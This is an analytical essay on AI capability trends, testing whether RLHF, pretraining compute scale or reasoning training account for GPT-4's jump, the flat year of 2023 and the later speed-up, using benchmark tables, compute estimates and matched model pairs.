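GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November and joined Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

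## Testing RLHF and pretraining compute as causes of the early jump and the flat year

GPT-4 was far ahead of earlier models in March 2023, and no model clearly beat it for almost a year. People usually credit the jump either to RLHF, which reached the public with ChatGPT, or to pretraining compute, because GPT-4 used much more of it than any earlier model.

If RLHF drives capability, adding it to a finished pretrained model should raise that model's test scores. If pretraining compute drives capability, scores should rise when a developer pretrains a larger model and stall when nobody does.

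The claim that RLHF made models better can mean that it added ability the pretrained model lacked, that it only made existing ability easier to draw out (which researchers call elicitation), or that it made models popular enough to attract the money for later improvements. Comparing test scores can refute the first claim without refuting the other two.

### The InstructGPT experiment

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and had contractors compare its answers with GPT-3's. The prompts came from customers whose requests were not in the training data. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training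 data, had similar preferences.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had improved helpfulness more than a hundredfold increase in size, at least on requests from OpenAI's customers. This doesn't show that the small model had become more capable than the large one. GPT-3 was at a disadvantage largely because it didn't treat prompts as requests. When the researchers put a few well-chosen examples in front of each of GPT-3's prompts, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85 to 71 per cent. In log odds, the scale that the reward model uses, InstructGPT's lead fell from 1.73 to 0.90, so the added examples closed about half of the gap without any training. Two of the researchers had found them in a contest in which each spent an hour trying out prompts.

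RLHF initially lowered GPT-3's scores on standard benchmarks for reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common sense (HellaSwag) and translation from French. Mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning reduced all these drops and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the other three scores remained below GPT-3's. Truthfulness improved: on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

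### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI ran a more direct test on GPT-4. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it gave the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams to the pretrained model and to the same model after RLHF. The pretrained model averaged 73.7 per cent, and the RLHF model averaged 74.0 per cent.

Individual exams moved a good deal more, in both directions:

| Exam | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
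|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT (law school entrance) | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| AP Biology | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| SAT, mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| SAT, writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

Some of this is noise. The chemistry gain amounts to seven questions on a 60-question exam. The change in the average is more informative, and it is tiny, at 0.3 percentage points. If these exams separated models as sharply as WinoGrande does, that change would equal about 0.4 points on the ECI, compared with GPT-4's lead of at least 7 points over GPT-3.5.

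The test barely measures how well a model follows instructions, because a multiple-choice question specifies exactly what form the answer should take. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for free-response questions, because its way of sampling those answers probably favours a model that follows instructions.

### Added ability or elicitation?

One way to test whether RLHF adds ability or mainly teaches a model what people want from it is to give the pretrained model some worked examples and compare it with the RLHF model. If RLHF adds ability, the RLHF model should stay ahead. Its lead should shrink if RLHF mainly teaches what people want, because the pretrained model can learn much of that from the examples.

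Anthropic reported this pattern in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). After RLHF, its models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on tests without examples in the prompt, but no better on tests with them. Smaller models got worse on a wide range of tests. RLHF thus seems to work only on fairly capable pretrained models.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family allows a similar check. *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ran OpenAI's old models on the same tests under the same settings. Code-davinci-002 is the pretrained model that started the GPT-3.5 series. All figures are percentages.

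| Test | Worked examples | GPT-3 (pretrained) | code-davinci-002 (pretrained) | text-davinci-002 (fine-tuned) | text-davinci-003 (RLHF) | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 5 | 34.3 | 69.1 | 62.1 | 63.7 | 83.7 |
| BBH, mixed reasoning | 3 | 39.1 | 71.6 | 66.0 | 69.0 | 84.9 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 8 | 12.1 | 60.2 | 47.3 | 59.4 | 92.1 |
| MBPP, short programs | 3 | 4.6 | 67.3 | 70.2 | 77.0 | 85.5 |
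| HumanEval, short programs | 0 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 29.3 | 57.6 | 66.3 |

The big gains on the first three tests come from pretraining, between GPT-3 and code-davinci-002 and again at GPT-4. Supervised fine-tuning lowered these scores, and the RLHF model recovered only part of the loss.

Programming gives the strongest evidence that RLHF added ability. The RLHF model scores 33 points higher than the pretrained model on HumanEval, but HumanEval is the only test here that gives no examples. On MBPP, which also asks for short Python programs but gives three examples, the gain is 10 points. In log odds, it is about a third as large as the HumanEval gain. Most of the HumanEval gain therefore looks like elicitation of ability the pretrained model already had, and a smaller part may be added ability. Even that part may not come from RLHF, because OpenAI may have changed other things between these models.

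A second comparison of the same family, *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), covered 21 language-understanding datasets and found that RLHF made answers more human-like but reduced the models' ability to solve some tasks. *FLASK* (2023) is a partial exception. It found that a version of the open model Vicuna-13B with RLHF was better at logical thinking than the version without it, but scored lower on every other skill. The paper suggests that poor preference data caused the losses.

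More recent studies isolate the effect of preference training in small open models. Many use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) collects results for Llama-3-8B. RLHF with proximal policy optimisation raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from 15.2 to 28.4 per cent, and its GSM8K score from 72.1 to 74.3 per cent. In log odds, the gain in instruction following is seven times the gain in mathematics. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), two variants with further DPO training scored 62.9 and 61.6 per cent on MMLU, compared with 64.0 for the comparison model.

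Preference training can teach a model something new if the preferred answers contain it. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) used preference training to update models' factual knowledge and substantially raised their accuracy on the new facts. Their average score on six general benchmarks changed by −2.1 to +0.2 percentage points.

Free-response tests can make the effect of post-training look very large. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), human graders gave the pretrained versions of DeepSeek-V3 and Ministral 3 less than 3 per cent of the available marks for literary and linguistic analysis, and gave the post-trained versions far more. The pretrained models answered every question but rarely supplied the analysis. The result can't show whether they were unable to analyse the texts or just didn't, and the pretrained and post-trained models also had different prompts and output limits.

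Elicitation can still raise the measured frontier, because tests only measure the abilities a model displays. But this rise should happen only once, when developers first adopt RLHF. It can't easily explain GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo, since OpenAI had used RLHF on both.

### Popularity and money

The claim about money is harder to test. RLHF probably helped make ChatGPT popular, since few people would have put up with a chatbot that answers a question with more questions. But OpenAI's paying developers had been using InstructGPT since early 2022 without a comparable boom, so the free chat interface must have mattered too.

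The investment that followed ChatGPT's success can't have produced GPT-4, because OpenAI released GPT-4 only 104 days after ChatGPT. If pretraining took about 90 days, as unofficially reported, a run that started on the day of ChatGPT's release would have left two weeks for RLHF and testing. OpenAI must have committed the chips to GPT-4 well before anyone knew that ChatGPT would succeed.

The money ChatGPT brought in could have affected progress in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, when its revenue was about $3.7 billion. Epoch's ranges for the number of chips, duration and hourly price of the GPT-4.5 training run imply that it cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, so most of the budget went on experiments and other models. Developers find better methods through experiments, so RLHF may have contributed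 a good deal to later progress by helping to pay for them. Nobody can measure how much, because nobody can observe what would have happened if ChatGPT had failed.

### The timing argument

The independent analyst who refitted METR's time horizons ruled out RLHF as the cause of the 2024 speed-up because InstructGPT came out two years earlier. This is a good argument against RLHF being the sole cause, since developers were already using it throughout 2022 and 2023.

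It doesn't rule out better RLHF, since developers may have improved their preference data and begun using AI feedback on a large scale around the time of the change. It also doesn't rule out delayed effects, such as ChatGPT's revenue paying for chips that arrived 18 months later. RLHF may also have been a precondition. If a later technique works only on models that already follow instructions, the trend will change when that technique arrives, even though RLHF was necessary too.

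### How much compute the leading models used

OpenAI published enough about GPT-3 to calculate its training compute exactly, but not enough about its successors, so outsiders have to estimate theirs. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates GPT-4's compute in two ways from unofficial reports. The first applies the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token to 280 billion parameters active for each token and 13 trillion tokens of text, which gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The second assumes 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 days at a third of their top speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which gives 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

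GPT-3.5's training compute can be estimated only by a rule of thumb. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, so GPT-3.5, as half a generation, should have used about ten times as much as GPT-3. The midpoint between GPT-3 and GPT-4 on a logarithmic scale is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Most of the other figures below come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Basis of the estimate |
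|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.015 | published by OpenAI |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | about 2.6 × 10^24 | 0.12 | midpoint of GPT-3 and GPT-4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 | chips and duration |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 (announced) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 | chips and test scores |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 0.8 | test scores |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 | test scores |
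| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 | test scores |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 | parameters and tokens |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.6 | reported cost |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.0 to 4.7 × 10^26 | 5 to 22 | chips and duration |
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 22 | chips and duration |

Using compute estimates based on test scores to show that compute explains scores would be circular. Epoch AI makes these estimates by fitting a curve of score against compute for models whose compute it knows, then reading off the compute that matches another model's score. A model that scores well because of better data will therefore appear to have used more compute. In checks on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For GPT-4.5 this method gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, only three times GPT-4's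 compute. The range in the table is instead based on Epoch's estimates that training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, and it assumes that the chips ran at a third of their top speed, as in the GPT-4 estimate.

Meta's Llama 3.1 models give a cleaner measure of the effect of compute, because Meta released several sizes at once and published the details. From the 8-billion-parameter model to the 405-billion one, compute rises 53-fold and Epoch AI's ECI score rises from 115.4 to 129.0, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The gain per tenfold increase falls from 11 points between the two smallest models to 4.5 between the two largest.

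If each tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points, the eightfold increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 should have added about 7. The measured gain was between 7 and 13 points, so compute can account for at least half of the jump and possibly all of it. However, the GPT-3.5 figure is little better than a guess.

### GPT-4.5 as a test of scale

GPT-4.5 is the best available test of what scale does without reasoning training. According to *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), OpenAI scaled up pretraining and used supervised fine-tuning and RLHF like those used for GPT-4o, along with some newer techniques. Fortune (2025) cites outside estimates of 4 or 5 trillion parameters, compared with as many as 1.8 trillion for GPT-4.

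The natural comparison for GPT-4.5 is the last version of GPT-4o, released three months earlier. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 on the ECI, 8.2 points above that version's 129.4. The midpoint of the compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is about ten times that for GPT-4o, so the expected gain at the Llama rate is 8 points. The compute estimates are too uncertain to justify such close agreement, since the true ratio could be anywhere from 2 to nearly 50.

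Others reached the same conclusion by other methods. tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and found GPT-4.5 on or slightly above it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, says in The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* that the model matched the company's projections from its earlier models. Chen had an interest in saying so, but the outside evidence supports his claim. xAI's Grok 3, another very large model, scores 139.1.

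The gains varied widely between tests. OpenAI's own figures include a small reasoning model, o3-mini, for comparison:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, factual questions | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU, exam questions in many languages | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
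| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

Scale helped most with mathematics and factual questions, less with fixing software, and least with the multilingual exam questions. o3-mini was still far ahead on mathematics and code. The improvements OpenAI stressed, fewer invented facts and more emotional intelligence, are hard to notice in casual use, as Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* pointed out at the time.

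GPT-4.5 was also very expensive. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, puts its price at 15 times GPT-4o's for input and ten times for output, and calls it a nail in the coffin for scaling laws. Lockwood is right about the economics, since Google's much smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash had come within two points of GPT-4.5 three weeks before GPT-4.5's release. But scaling laws predict how well a larger model will perform, not whether customers will pay for it, and GPT-4.5 performed about as well as expected.

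### Does a gap in larger runs explain the flat year?

The compute explanation predicts a lull when nobody trains a much larger model, and hardly any developers did in 2023. Gemini 1.0 Ultra is the only model from the period that Epoch AI places clearly above GPT-4 in training compute. It came out at the very end of the period, and the September 2026 edition of the ECI has no score for it. With 2.4 times GPT-4's compute, it might have added about 3 points.

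The gap had practical causes. A training run ten times as large as GPT-4's would have taken 900 days on the 25,000 A100 chips used for GPT-4, and more than nine months on the same number of H100s, which are about three times as fast. Even in 2024, no single cluster available to OpenAI was large enough for GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the company had to spread the run across several clusters (quoted in Lockwood). The constraint has since eased. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, describes a site that could do a tenfold run in about two weeks. The wait for GPT-4.5 was also long because OpenAI had put much of its effort into reasoning models, according to Chen.

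The gap in larger runs lasted a year longer than the plateau, which counts against this explanation. Between February and October 2024, the best non-reasoning score rose from 126.5 to 134.3, yet probably none of the models that set those records used much more than twice GPT-4's compute. The imputed compute figures are probably too high for such models, which would mean they used even less.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. At the Llama rate, tripling compute adds about 4 points, but the frontier rose 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A lack of larger training runs can help explain why 2023 was flat, but the frontier must also have lacked some other source of improvement that year.

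### Other explanations for the flat year

OpenAI's rivals set no records during the flat year because they started so far behind that they could improve very quickly without passing GPT-4. This doesn't explain why OpenAI itself failed to beat GPT-4.

A shortage of hard tests may also have hidden some gains, but it probably didn't create the plateau. The first GPT-4 already scored above 90 per cent on seven of the 23 accuracy tests that Zheng and colleagues ran. The other tests left plenty of room for improvement, and OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-4 did better on some of them and worse on others. It rose from 66 to 85 per cent on HumanEval, but fell from 84 to 78 on MMLU and from 39 to 25 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Models also made no clear progress in 2023 on METR's tasks, which are nowhere near saturated for models of that period.

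OpenAI also used its better methods to make models cheaper, which is the most convincing addition to the compute explanation. Every model it released in the two years after GPT-4 was smaller, according to tmychow, and leading models of mid-2024 such as GPT-4o were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 while performing at least as well. tmychow credits better data late in pretraining, fine-tuning on synthetic examples, and preference training with human and AI feedback. Improved RLHF may therefore have contributed, even though adding RLHF to a fixed model does little to raise test scores.

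GPT-4o mini gives a rough idea of how much these methods helped. Released 16 months after GPT-4, it scores 126.9, slightly more than GPT-4, and was trained with an estimated 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. The middle of that range is about a seventh of GPT-4's compute, which implies that the compute needed for a given score was falling about fourfold a year. The true rate could be anywhere from less than twofold to nearly tenfold, and the estimate excludes the compute used by any larger model that OpenAI used to help train GPT-4o mini.

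If developers used a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency to make models more capable instead of cheaper, ECI scores would rise by about 5 points a year. Frontier models gained almost none of that in 2023. From February to October 2024, the same rate would account for about 3 of the 7.8 points that non-reasoning models gained, and somewhat larger training runs for perhaps 2 more. The remaining 3 points are within the scores' margin of error.

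## Testing whether reasoning training explains the speed-up of 2024

Better data and somewhat larger training runs may be enough to explain how non-reasoning models improved during 2024, but they don't explain o1's score. It scored 142.7 on the ECI when OpenAI released it in December, while the best non-reasoning model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. Reasoning training is the obvious candidate to explain the gap, and it can be tested the way OpenAI tested RLHF on GPT-4, by comparing the same pretrained model with and without the extra training.

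### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two models built on the same or nearly the same pretrained model, only one of which has had reasoning training. The September 2026 scores from Epoch AI contain six likely pairs:

| Without reasoning training | ECI | With reasoning training | ECI | Gap | Reason to think they match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129.1 | o1-preview (September 2024) | 135.8 | 6.7 | Epoch AI's inference |
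| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 141.8 | 7.5 | Epoch AI's inference |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 | same name |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 | published training details |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 | same name, size and release date |
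| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 146.1 | 5.5 | same name |

Five of the six gaps lie between 5.5 and 7.5 points. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, has a score so uncertain that its gap could be anywhere from −4 to 12. For the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs, the two models' intervals don't overlap. If the errors are independent, the DeepSeek gap is between 3 and 11 points and the Qwen gap between 3 and 10. By comparison, RLHF raised GPT-4's average exam score by the equivalent of less than half a point.

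DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are the best-documented pair, but they differ in more than reasoning training. R1 also had fine-tuning and preference rewards, so the gap between the two models could overstate the effect of reasoning training. V3 had already learned from a reasoning model, which would narrow the gap. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training V3 on the outputs of an early R1-series model, a method called distillation. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, internal versions of R1 supplied the reasoning examples among the 1.5 million examples used to fine-tune V3.

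### What happened to scores during training

Scores recorded during training avoid most of these problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no fine-tuning and no preference rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training updates. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the final accuracy to 86.7 per cent. The model's answers also grew much longer, so the rise reflects both better reasoning and more inference compute. Accuracy jumped when DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum answer length.

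The main R1 model allows an even narrower comparison, because DeepSeek-AI tested it after each stage. The first two columns below show results from before and after the first run of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The third shows results for the finished model, after more fine-tuning and a second reinforcement learning run that included preference rewards.

| Test | Before | After | Finished R1 |
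|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 74.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 39.6 | 44.6 | 49.2 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, preferred answers | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard, preferred answers | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

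Reasoning training raised mathematics scores by 15 points but barely changed instruction following. The later stages mostly improved instruction following and added little in mathematics. This fits the finding that RLHF changes people's ratings of a model much more than its exam scores.

OpenAI's own results for o1 follow the same pattern, although OpenAI doesn't say which pretrained model it built o1 from. GPT-4o solved 9.3 per cent of the AIME problems, o1-preview 44.6 per cent and o1 74.4 per cent. On MMLU, where GPT-4o already scored 88.0 per cent, o1 reached only 90.8 per cent. OpenAI also published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and one against the compute used to answer. In both, accuracy rises in a nearly straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

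### A step or a steeper slope?

A matched pair measures a difference in score at one moment. If a developer applies a fixed amount of reasoning training to every new pretrained model, each scores about 6 points higher than it otherwise would. The frontier therefore rises by about 6 points once, then continues at its old rate. At the recent pace of 13 or 14 points a year, that one-time gain equals about half a year of progress.

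Reasoning training can make the slope steeper only if the gain from it grows each year. The best reasoning model's lead over the best non-reasoning model should then keep growing too.

| Date | Best reasoning model | Best non-reasoning model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini, 136.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 6.6 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1, 142.7 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.2 | 7.5 |
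| 27 February 2025 | o1, 142.7 | GPT-4.5, 137.6 | 5.0 |
| Late July 2025 | o3-pro, 147.5 | Kimi K2, 140.6 | 6.9 |

Counting Kimi K2 as a non-reasoning model in the last row is a judgement, since Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. On that classification, the reasoning models' lead barely changed in ten months. If they had gained 8 points a year on the others, as Epoch's two trend lines imply, the lead would have doubled to about 13 or 14 points. If they had gained 3 points a year, the difference between the trends when the flat year of 2023 is left out, the lead would have grown by only 2 or 3 points, too little to detect in scores this noisy.

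The lead may have grown since. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released in May 2026, scores 143.6, 15 points below GPT-5.5. But Instant is built for quick answers and may well be smaller too, so this comparison is much less controlled than the one between the Qwen models.

### How reinforcement learning scales

OpenAI's charts allow a rough estimate of whether developers could have scaled up reasoning training fast enough to add 3 to 8 points every year. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares the slopes for reinforcement learning and inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but each axis seems to cover a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more reinforcement learning raises AIME accuracy from about 33 to 66 per cent, and more inference compute raises it from about 20 to 80 per cent. In log odds, the gains are 1.4 and 2.8. Ord concluded that it takes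 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the effect of 100 times as much inference compute.

A chart from the launch of o3 extends the curve. Accuracy rises from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. The log odds of a correct answer therefore rise by 0.76 for each tenfold increase, close to the 0.69 from the o1 chart.

Ord also estimates that multiplying pretraining compute by 100 improves a model about as much as multiplying reinforcement learning compute by a million. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute therefore has about the same effect as three successive tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute. On Meta's Llama models, tenfold more pretraining compute added 8 ECI points, so tenfold more reinforcement learning compute should add about 2.7. Adding 3 points a year would require multiplying reinforcement learning compute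 by about 13 each year, and adding 8 would require multiplying it by about 1,000. These figures could easily be off by a factor of several, because they combine three rough estimates.

Even the higher figure was achievable for a while. Ord puts o3's reinforcement learning at ten times o1's, and suggests another tenfold increase for GPT-5. OpenAI released all three within eight months, which implies growth of more than 1,000-fold a year. The ECI rose 4.4 points from o1 to o3 and 2.9 from o3 to GPT-5, both more than the 2.7 predicted for each step, though other improvements must have contributed. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also describes GPT-5 as a case of scaling post-training, the stages after pretraining, on a smaller model.

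Such increases were practical only because reinforcement learning initially used so little compute. If it uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by 9 per cent. If it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggests that Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase after GPT-5 that would add little to the total, and none after that.

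Progress didn't slow down on that schedule. The frontier rose 12 points in the eight months after GPT-5 Pro came out in October 2025, faster than before. Perhaps developers found other sources of improvement, or perhaps the returns to reinforcement learning are better than Ord estimates. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues for the second explanation. It points out that Ord's estimate comes from a few dots on charts without numbers, and that OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently when it was such a small part of its spending. It also cites a study of scaling laws in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. That study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows that the slope can change but doesn't establish what the slope was at OpenAI.

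### The timing objection

The main argument against reasoning training as the cause is that the speed-up began before it. The best-fitting break in the ECI is 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The independent analyst who refitted METR's horizons got a similar date and noticed that, even if it is off by a month or two, several models with no reasoning training are already on the faster trend. Non-reasoning models from Claude 3 Opus onwards improve by almost 11 ECI points a year, compared with almost nothing in the year before.

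The break date is uncertain enough that the faster trend could still have started with o1-preview. But non-reasoning models improved too, whatever break date the fit gives.

Developers may also have used reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before they announced it. A commenter on the analyst's post argued this about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software engineering for its time. Its October 2024 version scores only 1.5 points less than o1-preview. The method was available, since DeepSeek researchers had published GRPO in a paper on mathematics in February 2024. But outsiders can't check whether Anthropic or OpenAI used anything similar on the models of that spring unless the companies publish their training methods. Calling this reasoning training also stretches the term, because these models didn't write long chains of thought.

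The third reply is that non-reasoning models learned from reasoning models. This certainly happened at DeepSeek. V3 had some of this help from the start, and in March 2025 DeepSeek released a new version. DeepSeek (2025) announced a "major boost in reasoning performance", and Microsoft's *DeepSeek V3 0324* gives the company's figures:

| Test | V3, December 2024 | V3, March 2025 | R1, January 2025 |
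|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 39.6% | 59.4% | 79.8% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 68.4% | 71.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9% | 81.2% | 84.0% |
| ECI | 133.1 | 137.1 | 139.7 |

In three months, the non-reasoning model had closed 60 per cent of the ECI gap to R1. *DeepSeek-V3-0324 Features*, an unofficial guide, attributes the gain to reinforcement learning techniques from R1's development. This is plausible, but only DeepSeek could confirm it. If it's right, the remaining gap of 2.6 points between the March version and R1 badly understates the effect of reasoning training. The steady lead of reasoning models in 2025 would also be weaker evidence against a steeper slope, because reasoning training would have been improving the non-reasoning models too.

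However, non-reasoning models could only learn from reasoning models that already existed. Distillation can help explain DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and perhaps GPT-4.5 two months later, but it's a poor explanation for the records that GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet set between April and June 2024, unless OpenAI and Anthropic already had capable reasoning models in-house.

The objection therefore holds against the claim that reasoning training ended the plateau, but not against the claim that it raised the frontier afterwards. From Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5, the frontier gained 23.5 points in just over 17 months. At 10.8 points a year, the pace of non-reasoning models after the plateau, it would have gained 15.5. The remaining 8 points, about a third of the total, are slightly more than one matched pair would predict. If non-reasoning models would have gained only 6 points a year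 without help from reinforcement learning, the share rises to almost two thirds. Most of the disagreement about how much reasoning training explains comes from the choice of baseline.

The analyst who raised the objection later came to a similar view after fitting separate lines to models with and without chains of thought. The two groups separated clearly, which the analyst took as good evidence that chains of thought were responsible. The analyst also noted that developers may have greatly increased reinforcement learning at the same time.

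### Better training or longer answers?

Reasoning models are trained differently and use far more compute on each answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* tried to measure both effects in units of pretraining compute. It fitted a curve of test score against pretraining compute for one family of models, used the curve to estimate how much compute would match the reasoning model's score, and divided this by the compute of the model without reasoning training. On GPQA, o1 scored about as well as GPT-4o would be expected to with nine times as much pretraining compute. Across tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with about 10 in the middle. At Llama's rate of 8 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 10 times would be worth about 8 points, a little more than most of the matched pairs show. Reasoning training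 probably added less than 20 per cent to the models' training compute.

Epoch used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, to separate the effects of reasoning training and inference compute. Epoch assumed that the model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved about half of its total gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch attributed this half to training and the rest to inference compute.

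Ord used the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* but disagreed with this division. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so part of the gain attributed to training comes from longer answers. Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score against the number of tokens it wrote at different settings, then extended the line back to the length of its predecessor's answers. The difference between the line and the predecessor's score at that length is the effect of training alone. The rest of the gain comes from writing more tokens, up to about 30 times as many.

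| Test | Total gain, percentage points | Same length of answer | Longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 34 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's division seems better than Epoch's for working out what a reasoning model costs to run. It doesn't show that 92 per cent of the gain on the mock AIME would have happened without reasoning training, because the table doesn't give the older model's score with 30 times as many tokens.

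In OpenAI's tests, sampling 64 answers and keeping the most common one raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent, despite using 64 times the inference compute. A single answer from o1 scored 74.4 per cent. Voting isn't the same as thinking for longer, and GPT-4o might have gained more from a better use of the compute. Still, extra inference compute seems to help little until reinforcement learning has taught the model to use it. Ord agrees that the training enabled the longer chains of thought. The effects of training and inference compute multiply, so the percentage credited to each depends on which is added first.

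The causes are also hard to separate in later models because the tasks changed. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* argues that models use more compute partly because they are doing bigger jobs. A program ten times as long takes about ten times as many tokens to write, and also takes a person longer. Only an increase in compute relative to the cost of a person doing the same job should count as inference scaling. The essay tentatively attributes most of the progress in 2025 to models doing bigger jobs, but its charts use invented data.

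In the comments, Ord replied that METR's actual cost curves don't show each new model beating the last at every budget. The curves of several OpenAI models cross. The essay's author answered that these curves come from stopping an agent early, which underestimates what the agent could do if it knew its budget in advance, and Ord accepted the point. Neither side has the data to settle this for long software tasks. The distinction doesn't matter for the AIME, because GPT-4o and o1 were given the same problems, so the longer answers are inference scaling in the strict sense.

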